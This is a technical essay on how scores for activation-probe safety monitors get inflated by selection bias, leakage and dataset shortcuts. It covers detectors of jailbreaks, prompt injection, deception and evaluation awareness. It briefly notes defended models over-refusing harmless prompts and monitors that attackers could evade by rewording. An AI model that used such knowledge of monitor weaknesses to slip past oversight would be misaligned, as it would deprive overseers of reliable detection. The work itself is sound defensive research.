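Once a team has stored a model's activations, it can train a linear probe on 60 prompts in well under a second, so it can try thousands of probes. Each probe has far more weights than there are labelled prompts. This makes probes especially prone to selection bias, even without test-set leakage.

### How a probe gets its weights

Most linear probes are logistic regressions. Such a probe takes the activations $x$ of a prompt at one layer, often averaged over the tokens, and estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful:

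$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight per activation, and $b$ is an offset. If $w\cdot x+b$ is 0, the probability is 50%, and if it is 3, the probability is 95%. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\ln p(x_i)+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p(x_i))\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful training prompt and 0 for a benign one. The sum is large if the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The last term penalises large weights, and the builders choose its strength $\lambda$.

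Llama-3.1-8B, an open model common in probe studies, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a probe on one layer has 4,097 numbers to adjust. To classify 60 training prompts perfectly, it is enough to solve 60 equations in which $w\cdot x_i+b$ equals 1 for each harmful prompt and −1 for each benign one. With 4,097 unknowns, a solution almost always exists, whatever the labels are. (Two identical prompts with opposite labels would be an exception.)

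In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how this changes as the number of points grows. For $N$ points in $D$ dimensions with no special alignment, a linear rule can separate this share of all possible labellings:

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{D}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

This is also the probability of getting at most $D$ heads in $N-1$ coin tosses. With 4,096 activations, the share is 100% for up to 4,097 prompts and falls to half at 8,194. A probe could therefore fit any labelling of the team's 200 prompts, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that it found a real pattern. If the team had used only 20 activations, fixed in advance, a linear rule could separate about 1% of the labellings of 60 prompts, and a perfect fit would be good evidence of a pattern.

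When the classes are separable, training without a penalty never converges, because once the probe separates them, doubling all the weights raises the probability of every correct label. The penalty stops this growth and favours rules that leave a wide gap between the classes. A penalty that is too strong makes the probe ignore useful differences. Choosing the best strength requires held-out data, so the penalty is one more choice that uses up labels.

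A probe can have many weights without overfitting badly. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on 3,175 examples for 1,000 passes through the data and saw at most mild overfitting on validation sets.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose the team runs an ordinary sweep on a model with 32 layers.

| Choice | What it determines | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Which activations the probe uses | 32 |
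| Token position or pooling | Whether the probe uses the last token, an average, a maximum or a weighted sum | 6 |
| Penalty | How strongly training holds down the weights | 8 |
| Seed | The starting weights, or the way the data are split | 1 or more |
| Threshold | Which scores count as harmful | Any value |

The first three rows alone give 1,536 configurations. The seed for the starting weights matters for probes with hidden layers or learned token weights, because training can reach different solutions. It has little effect on logistic regression with a penalty, which has a single best solution. A seed that controls the split affects every kind of probe, because it changes which prompts the team trains and tests on.

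In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 48 probes for each combination of model, dataset and numerical precision, using four depths, four token positions and three probe designs. Three models, two datasets and three precisions gave 864 probes, of which Khatri kept 768 because one model produced invalid activations at one precision. Khatri was testing whether a probe's accuracy changes when the model runs with a different batch size or precision than when the probe was trained, not trying to find the best probe. For probes on the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 points, which is far less than selection among 48 probes can add on a small test set. Retraining with the same seed reproduced every score exactly, but Khatri did not measure the effect of changing the training seed.

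### Reporting the best layer

Suppose the team trains one probe at each of the 32 layers, and all have a true AUROC of 0.90. With 100 test prompts, each measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.033. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.97. Neighbouring layers carry similar information, so a correlation of 0.75 between the errors is more realistic. The best layer would then score about 0.93. With the same correlation, if the team tried all 1,536 configurations on the test prompts, the best would score about 0.955.

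A paper's tables often show signs that the layer was chosen by its test score. One sign is a column of test scores labelled "best layer" with no mention of validation data. Another is a different layer for each model or dataset, without a rule set in advance. If a paper reports scores for every layer, a reader can also compare neighbouring layers. A useful layer usually has neighbours that do nearly as well, so on a few hundred examples, a single layer that scores several points above both neighbours is probably lucky. The median score over layers is safer, though it is too low if some layers really are worse.

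### Selection on held-out data in critical papers

Papers that warn about inflated scores can also use test results to choose probe settings. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes for malicious prompts on datasets absent from training, to show that ordinary cross-validation overstates how well the probes generalise. But its table comparing four language models uses the layer and token position with the best accuracy on those same held-out datasets.

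Fomin lists seven combinations of layer and position for Llama-3.1-8B, with held-out accuracy from 71.6% to 82.3% and an average of 76.7%. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts, so sampling individual prompts adds little random error. But the prompts come from only 17 datasets, and a single dataset can determine which layer scores highest. Accuracy was 8.1 points higher at layer 27 than at layer 25, and about 6.5 of those points came from BIPIA, a collection of attacks hidden in emails, code and tables. Moving the probe from the last token of the user's message to the last token before the reply raised layer 31's accuracy on one dataset from 43% to 65% and lowered it on another from 71% to 29%. A team with a new dataset might therefore need a different layer or position.

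This selection raises the held-out scores, so the gap Fomin argues for between cross-validation and new datasets is, if anything, larger than the table shows. The effect on the Llama row is probably small. Its AUROC of 0.912 is from layer 31, although layer 27's accuracy was half a point higher.

GuardNet, the detector of Neves and colleagues, is a set of small text-reading networks, not a probe, but selecting its threshold raises the same problem and favours the reported results. On 50 synthetic prompts, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. Neves and colleagues warn that tuning a threshold on the final test set gives overly optimistic results. Yet they rank eight detectors on the 200 JailbreakBench prompts by each detector's best F1 over all thresholds on those same prompts, and call this a blind evaluation. GuardNet's best F1 there is 0.714, at a threshold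 of 0.80 instead of the 0.65 they had calibrated. At 0.80, it wrongly flags 53% of the benign prompts and does only slightly better than flagging every prompt.

### A hundred seeds for Gemini's probes

Kramár and colleagues separated the data for choosing from the data for scoring more strictly. Their training, validation and test sets for cyberattack requests shared no prompts. They set thresholds using a weighted sum of validation errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question.

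They also removed a serious leak. To test very long inputs, they had inserted harmful requests into large amounts of code, which gave 2,147 examples. Of these, 1,711 contained requests from the short training data, so the researchers kept only the other 436. Nearly all the miss rates they report for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, so the final test set seems to have had only 231 cases. The probe they selected missed 3.03%, or seven attacks, with a 95% interval from 1.5% to 6.1%.

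For each probe design, they trained 100 versions with different seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, a weighted average of error rates. They then compared the designs by test loss. The table shows six of their ten designs. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and a rolling attention probe takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. MultiMax probes use the highest-scoring tokens. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, in this case one for a probe, and builds on the best versions.

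| Probe design | Test loss, median seed | Test loss, best seed on validation data | Test loss, best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Linear, average over tokens | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

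Kramár and colleagues conclude that trying many seeds finds probes that do better on both validation and test data. The test losses support this, because the test prompts weren't used to choose the seed. If the seeds differed only by luck on the validation set, the chosen ones would on average do no better than the median on the test data. Eight of the ten designs improved, one stayed the same and one got worse. The average gain was 0.008, but two unstable designs account for about 70% of the total, and the median gain was 0.003.

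The last column shows the results if a team picked its seed on the test data. The attention probe's loss would fall from 0.035 to 0.018, moving it from sixth to second among the ten designs. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to this ideal. They may be partly right, since their validation data lacked the long inputs in the test sets, but the lowest of 100 test losses is also partly due to luck, which no validation set could reproduce.

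Kramár and colleagues also conclude that the choice of design matters over 13 times as much as the choice of seed. They compared the best design, judged by test loss, with an averaging linear probe that may have been poorly trained. On a collection of public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while earlier researchers' logistic regression reached 0.944. They attribute this gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Some of the apparent advantage of elaborate designs could therefore come from better-suited settings.

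Each design got the same 100 attempts, and resampling the seeds showed how often one design would beat another. The selected probe beat the ordinary attention probe in over 99.6% of the resamples, but it beat the AlphaEvolve probe in only 51%. This method accounts for luck in the seeds but not in the choice of test prompts.

AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs. Kramár and colleagues think much of its large early improvement came from lucky random seeds. The designs also gained less on test data than the validation curve suggested. The search used some long inputs that the researchers otherwise kept for testing, but they doubt this contaminated the results much, because the same designs worked well on another model and other datasets.

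### When only a few positive examples exist

Kramár and colleagues had hundreds of attacks for validation, but deception researchers often have far fewer examples. In 2026, one researcher trained probes on small open models to tell honest from deceptive answers in role-playing dialogues. With a single split into training and validation data, AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed. The validation set contained about 17 honest dialogues and probably about 40 deceptive ones. With that few examples, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.93 is about 0.034, so chance alone would produce such a range over six or seven splits.

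The researcher had required an AUROC of at least 0.94 before going on to further tests. Five-fold cross-validation, which tests on all 84 honest dialogues in turn, gave 0.9365 for Llama-3.1-8B. The score from the luckiest seed would have been well above the minimum. The shortfall of 0.0035 is only about a quarter of the standard error, so this narrow failure is inconclusive, as a narrow pass would have been.

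Training, by contrast, may need few examples of the rare class. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or all available negatives (1,750 for spam emails and 340 for MASK, a test of whether a model lies). Using all the negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost vanished.

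They avoided several kinds of selection by fixing one layer per model and one penalty in advance, using no validation set for the main results, and averaging over ten random splits for these two tasks. However, the average gains cover only the five designs with the highest AUROC, which they apparently picked by test score. In additional experiments, they chose the penalty with a separate pool of labelled examples and did not count these examples in the stated number of positives. Perez and colleagues would call this tuned few-shot learning.

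The results show that a few positive examples can be enough to train a probe, but a team with only a few could not confirm that its probe works. Tyagi and Heimersheim measured reliability on a balanced test set. With only ten positive test examples, the standard error would be about 0.07, which is larger than the gains they report.

They also filtered the spam test set, keeping only emails that the language model classified correctly when prompted, to test whether a probe can detect information the model already has. The prompted classifier would score 100% on this test set by construction, so the results cannot show whether a probe would be better than a prompt. The results may also overstate performance on ordinary email, because the filter removed the emails that the model misclassified.

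### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can score highly on held-out data by memorising items that also appear in its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that predict properties of words, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They gave each distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy on the real task.

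The team could adapt this to its 40 requests, each worded five ways, by giving each request a random label that all five wordings share. If a probe then scored well above chance on the control task, this would show that the training and test prompts overlap.

Shuffling labels across individual prompts tests for faults in the procedure itself. No pattern remains to learn, so even a very flexible probe should score 50% on held-out prompts if the procedure is sound. If the team shuffles the labels, trains at all 32 layers and reports the best test AUROC, it will get about 0.56 on average with a correlation of 0.75 between layers, which reveals the selection bias. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clean result from this kind of test on a yes-or-no task, where control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% and real probes reached at least 99.97%.

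Labels can also be shuffled only among examples that share a known cue, to test whether a probe detects more than that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from a model's hidden states at various positions. Success rates differed between positions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the position alone. The controls therefore used labels shuffled only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, so they had detected more than the position.

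*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that random word labels make an unnatural task, for which the best classifier is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe is too flexible.

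### Baselines that use only the text

To test whether a probe needs the model's activations at all, which random labels cannot show, the team can train a simple classifier on the words or character sequences of the same 60 prompts, choose its settings on the same validation set and test it on the same 100 prompts. If this classifier scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording. The probe may still be a useful monitor, but a claim that it reveals a model's hidden intention to deceive would need other evidence.

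Such baselines can be strong. Neves and colleagues cite a linear classifier on character sequences that reached an F1 of 0.92 at detecting prompt injections, while Meta's much larger Prompt-Guard-2 reached 0.59 on the same test set. Comparing a probe with a ready-made text detector is a weaker check, because the detector had different training data. Fomin's probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), while the text classifier LlamaGuard caught 28.9% at a similar false-positive rate. On plainly harmful requests, LlamaGuard caught 97.4% and the probe caught 64.7%. These differences may reflect what each classifier was trained to detect more than any advantage of activations over text.

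The same question applies to the deception probes on small models. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers, and the researcher only passed them through models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On one dataset about models that deliberately underperform, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on every small model. None of these small models was deceiving anyone, so the probes must have relied on information in the text itself.

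## When training and test sets share the same shortcuts

Suppose the team's 100 harmful prompts all come from a forum where people swap attacks, and its 100 benign prompts all come from a homework-help site. The team removes duplicates, keeps rewordings of a request together, splits the data before any preprocessing, and tests one probe once. No test example has leaked and there is no selection bias, but the probe can still score 100% by detecting the forum's style, because the test prompts come from the same two websites as the training prompts.

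The forum's style is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but not in real use, where harmful and harmless requests arrive through the same chat window. If a cue agrees with the label in 95% of the team's prompts, a probe that detects only the cue will score about 95% on the test set. The same probe will do no better than chance on real users' requests if the cue is unrelated to harm there.

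More data from the same two websites would not help, and could make the team's choices worse. Suppose a probe at one layer detects harmful intent and is 85% accurate on prompts from any source, while a probe at another layer detects the cue and is 95% accurate on the team's data. The cue detector would score higher about nine times in ten with 40 validation prompts, and practically always with 4,000. Shuffling the labels does not expose the problem either, because it also breaks the link between the cue and the label.

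### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, measured the effect of training and test sets sharing sources in a workshop paper on probes that detect malicious prompts. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. Fomin merged two datasets with the same setup, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones.

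With data like these, a classifier can do well by knowing only each prompt's source. If it gave every prompt the most common label of its source, it would be right about 90% of the time. Ranking the prompts by the share of malicious examples in their source would give an AUROC of about 0.97. In Mosscap, a dataset of some 10,000 attempts to extract a password, every prompt is labeled "malicious" and begins with the same developer instruction to keep the password secret. A probe could learn to flag that instruction, and would then also flag harmless questions to the same chatbot, such as one about the weather.

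Ordinary cross-validation mixes the datasets, so the probe has trained on every source it meets in the test. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a classifier on all datasets except $D_i$, tests it on $D_i$, and repeats this for each dataset:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole collection and $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained without $D_i$. Researchers in other areas of machine learning had already used this method when Fomin applied it to detecting malicious prompts.

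| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, unseen datasets | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For the last model, subtracting the two scores gives 16.9 points. On Llama, the share of malicious-benign pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Six of the datasets have official test sets, and the AUROC on those was 0.997, so testing on separate data from the same sources revealed the problem no better than cross-validation did.

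The gap varied widely between datasets. On SafeGuard, accuracy was 97.9% on the official test set and 96.7% when the probe had trained without that dataset. On Jayavibhav, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Half of Jayavibhav's prompts are malicious, so recognising that a prompt came from this dataset would not help the probe predict its label. The probe may have learned wordings that go with one label within that dataset, the other datasets may lack its kinds of attack, or its annotators may have used a different definition of malicious.

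These differences also make the averages less precise. Accuracy on unseen datasets averaged 80.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points between datasets. If the 17 datasets are a random sample of possible sources, the standard error is 4 points and the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 89%, despite the 105,000 prompts.

Fomin's AUROC figures have another weakness because the pooled AUROC ranks scores from all the datasets together, although a different probe scored each one. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, pairs from different datasets end up in the wrong order even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports both the average AUROC within datasets and the pooled AUROC for a later benchmark. A probe with a hidden layer scored 0.844 within datasets but only 0.747 after pooling. A linear probe scored 0.814 within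 datasets and 0.796 after pooling, so pooling probably explains only a small part of the gap for Fomin's linear probes.

Shared sources can also change which method looks best. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) compares probes on seven safety benchmarks and nine language models. One probe uses only the difference between the two classes' average activations. When the training data included all seven benchmarks, this probe trailed probes with a fitted boundary by 0.043 AUROC. On benchmarks absent from training, it tied with a fitted linear probe at 0.889. Fitting a boundary seems to have helped only on the benchmarks used in training.

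### Whether shortcuts explain Fomin's gap

A probe may score lower on unseen datasets because it relied on shortcuts or because the new datasets are harder. Fomin looked for shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any one token. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time.

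A classifier trained on these features correctly identified the source dataset for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. With raw activations, its accuracy was 89.1%. The information needed for a shortcut is therefore easy to find, but these results do not show that the probe for malicious prompts uses it. Some of this information is also legitimate, because a dataset of password attacks should look different from a dataset of office emails.

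To find the features that the probe might be misusing, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe, $w_j$, with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after leaving out dataset $i$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means no single dataset is responsible for the weight. Fomin counted features below 0.5 as shortcuts, which included 14 of the 50 most important features (28%) on Llama and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama it would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

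The measure can also misclassify a real sign of attack as a shortcut. For example, a feature that detects requests for a secret password is useful to a monitor, but it would lose most of its weight if Mosscap were left out, because nearly all such requests come from Mosscap. Mosscap alone accounts for six of the shortcuts on Llama.

When Fomin removed the 14 features identified as shortcuts, average AUROC on the unseen mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. They could still be the cause, because more than 131,000 features remain, and Fomin suggests that some of these carry the same information as those removed.

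Fomin also tried removing more of the information about the source, by deleting the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, while deleting 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. The targeted deletion raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 on a collection of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. The signals for source and for malice seem to overlap, so deleting one damages the other.

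This deletion was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried, and none closed the gap.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on unseen datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4, unstable across seeds |
| Delete the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets extra weight, but less than that | −0.5 |
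| Give every attack category the same total weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so better settings may exist. A later change to the input helped more. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised average AUROC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen.

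### Probes that flag bread recipes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested for shortcuts by changing the prompts. They trained probes on the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The benign training examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training, Dolly (benign), HarmBench (malicious) and AdvBench (malicious). The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

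| Malicious training data | Familiar sources | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 15 to 99 points. That range fits the malicious datasets, but some losses on Dolly were as small as 4 points.

The probes did much worse than a coin toss, which would have caught half the malicious prompts. Ignorance alone would not explain this result. The probes probably relied on grammar. Alpaca consists largely of instructions ("give three tips"), while ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions. A probe that learned to classify questions as malicious and instructions as benign would score almost perfectly on these two sources. AdvBench's harmful requests are mostly instructions, so the same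 probe would classify nearly all of them as benign.

Several experiments point to surface patterns of this kind. A word-counting classifier was above 95% accurate on most combinations of familiar datasets, and probes on the models' first layer, where little processing has happened, reached 94% to 98%. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless but keep the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions in a different style, the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

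The probes may have flagged the bread prompts partly because they had memorised similar training prompts. One of the datasets, MaliciousInstruct, has only 100 prompts, a fifth of which were for testing. Accuracy on 20 prompts must be a multiple of 5%, but one reported result for the harmless versions is 11%, so the test must have included rewritten training prompts. A probe with thousands of weights could have flagged those as near-copies of prompts it had memorised, then stopped flagging them once GPT-4o changed the style. Testing the probes only on rewrites of held-out prompts would separate the effect of memorisation from a general response to sentence structure.

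The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words ("How to kill a Python process"). Memorization cannot explain this result. Three of the same models, when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, were at least 96.5% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models may have been trained on these public datasets, but their accuracy still suggests that the models contain the relevant information and that the probes failed to use it.

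Fine-tuning can produce similar shortcuts. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined language models that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist injected instructions. In the training data, the attack often comes at the end of the prompt. When Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, one defended version of Llama 3 refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the undefended model. Inserting a single word common in attacks raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, while inserting a technical term of similar length did not.

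### A probe that depended on one tag

Probes for a model's inner states are especially vulnerable to shared shortcuts, because researchers usually create those states by changing the prompt. In 2026, one researcher trained a probe to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored, and the probe reached an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC fell to 0.50 when the researcher removed a single tag from the prompt, but barely changed when the researcher instead removed a random stretch of text of the same length.

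The random deletion is an important control because cutting any text from a prompt changes the activations and could have disrupted the probe. Only deleting the tag had an effect, so the probe's perfect score depended entirely on the tag. The researcher concluded that the probe was detecting the prompt's text rather than the model's belief.

Deleting the tag does not by itself prove that the probe was detecting text rather than the model's belief about being monitored. The tag identified the kind of user, and the model was supposed to infer from this whether anyone was monitoring it. Without the tag, the model had no basis for that belief, so even a perfect detector of the belief would have fallen to 0.50. A better test would keep the tag but make it irrelevant to monitoring, or announce the monitoring in other words. If the probe's output followed the tag in both cases, the probe would be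 detecting text.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports a test of probes meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated or is in real use. In ordinary training data, evaluation prompts also have the format of a benchmark. When benchmark questions appeared in a deployment setting, the standard probes classified more than 94% of them as evaluation, at every layer. Probes trained on pairs that separated format from setting learned to tell the settings apart. So the activations did contain the desired information, but probes could fit the original data without using it.

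Some probes pass such checks. The researcher who tested the monitoring probe also tested a probe for harmful requests, using harmful and harmless prompts that shared the same alarming words. On families of prompts absent from its training, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.97, while a classifier based on word counts reached 0.55. The researcher had used the same score to pick the probe's layer from five candidates, but choosing among five similar layers could not explain such a large difference.

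### Leakage or distribution shift

Researchers disagree about what to call this kind of error. The forum and homework prompts fit Kapoor and Narayanan's broad definition of leakage, because the team's choice of sources created a link between style and label that doesn't exist in real requests, and the classifier learned that link.

The case for calling this distribution shift rather than leakage is that the training set contained no test prompts or relatives of them. The score is unbiased for new prompts from the same two websites. It misleads only when someone applies it to a different population, where almost every classifier does somewhat worse. If every such loss counted as leakage, the word would cover any failure to generalise, including failures on attacks invented after the team collected its data.

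Calling the problem leakage rather than distribution shift affects who has made the mistake. If it is leakage, Fomin's cross-validated 0.996 is a faulty result that a reviewer should reject. If it is distribution shift, 0.996 correctly answers a narrow question, and the mistake is quoting it for a wider one. The paper's title refers to distribution shift, but its text also describes classifiers exploiting signals of dataset identity that are available to them in cross-validation.

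Duplicates and shortcuts also call for different fixes. A duplicate in the test set inflates the score but may not make the classifier any worse, so a new split is enough. A shortcut can make the classifier worse, because relying on the shortcut is enough to do well in training. The team with the forum and homework prompts cannot repair its monitor by splitting the data differently. It can't run a leave-one-dataset-out test either, since leaving out the forum would remove all the harmful prompts. To fix the monitor, the team needs harmful and benign prompts from the same sources.

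A workable way to distinguish leakage from distribution shift is to ask whether the builders could have found the problem in their own data. The team could have found that every harmful prompt came from one website by making a table of sources and labels. That is a flaw in the evaluation, and "leakage" is a fair name for it if the team claims that the monitor works on other people's prompts. If users start sending a new kind of attack next year, the team could not have found it in today's data, so "distribution shift" is the better term. Both problems probably contribute to Fomin's gap of 8 to 16 points, but the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

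### Whether leaving a dataset out is too harsh

One objection to leave-one-dataset-out testing is that it measures a handicap the finished monitor will not have. A company that deploys a monitor will train it on every source it has, probably more than an academic benchmark includes. The test always removes one source, which may be the only one with a particular kind of attack. When Mosscap is left out, the probe has to recognise password extraction after training on hardly any examples of it.

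Training on many sources instead of very few helps a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with one benign and one malicious source, and these caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the malicious source. Fomin's probe on the same model, trained on 16 datasets, caught 91% of AdvBench without having trained on it. The corresponding figures for HarmBench are 8% or 29% for Wang and colleagues' probes and 43% for Fomin's. The two studies used different training methods, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

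Adding still more sources has so far achieved much less. David and colleagues used 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts, including most of Fomin's. Cross-validation again gave a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.998, while the average on unseen datasets was between 0.81 and 0.92 for five probe designs. Sixteen datasets appear in both studies with nearly the same contents. With a linear probe, accuracy on these was higher than in Fomin's study for eight datasets and lower for the other eight, and the median change was zero. (Training settings also differed, so this is not a clean experiment.)

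New data sources can also introduce new shortcuts. Two of the added datasets contain harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools. When David and colleagues left each of these datasets out of training in turn, the linear probe wrongly flagged 99.6% of the prompts in one and 92.7% in the other. It also flagged 100% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in tool output. A probe that flags any use of tools would produce all three results. Two probes with more elaborate designs flagged less than 1% of one of the harmless datasets but about 97% of the other. Some of these errors may come from thresholds that do not transfer between datasets.

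The size of the gap also depends on the probe and the scoring method. David and Fomin ranked each unseen dataset's malicious prompts against one shared pool of benign prompts. Probes that combined all tokens had an average AUROC between 0.91 and 0.97 on three models, closer to the cross-validated scores than Fomin's results. The objection is therefore right about some published gaps, which a better probe or another metric would shrink.

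Leave-one-dataset-out scores can also be too high. About 10.5% of the prompts in Fomin's benchmark have an exact copy in another dataset. All of these are benign, and their copies stay in the training data when one dataset is left out. Datasets by different makers may also resemble each other more than they resemble real traffic. When Fomin left out a whole category of attacks, accuracy on plainly harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the probe could no longer train on AdvBench when tested on HarmBench, or the reverse. Neither test includes an attacker who studies the monitor and changes the wording until a request gets through.

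## What inflated scores mean for safety monitors

A deployed monitor has to find a few harmful conversations among a huge number of harmless ones, and its builders have to set the threshold before those conversations arrive. Most benchmarks are easier. In many, about half the examples are harmful, and researchers can pick the threshold after seeing the scores.

### A hundred harmful conversations in a million

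Suppose the team reports that its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but selection bias, leakage or shortcuts distorted the evaluation, and the real figures are 70% and 1%. The company's chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations, and 100 of them are harmful.

| | As reported | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 95 | 70 |
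| Harmful conversations missed | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 9,999 |
| Total alerts | 1,095 | 10,069 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 8.7% | 0.7% |

The last row is the monitor's precision. With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of harmful conversations, it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For rare harms, precision is close to $r\pi/f$, where $r$ is recall, $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are harmful, and $f$ is the false-positive rate. The tenfold rise in false positives therefore cuts precision to about a tenth of its earlier value, while the fall in recall lowers it by only about a quarter. By the rule of three, the team's 50 benign test prompts were far too few to establish a false-positive rate of 0.1% anyway.

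Precision on a test set can be misleading if harm is more common there than in real use. *StepShield* (2026) compares monitors for AI agents that go rogue. Its best monitor had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Since 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, a base rate the paper calls realistic, about 60% of the monitor's alerts were correct. If only one case in 10,000 were rogue, the same monitor would raise about 56,000 alerts per million cases, and 0.17% of them would be correct.

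### Why AUROC hides the difference

If the scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with the reported rates has an AUROC of 0.9996, and one with the real rates has 0.978. This difference of only 0.02 corresponds to a more than twelvefold difference in precision. The AUROC of Fomin's probe fell further on unseen datasets, from 0.996 to 0.912.

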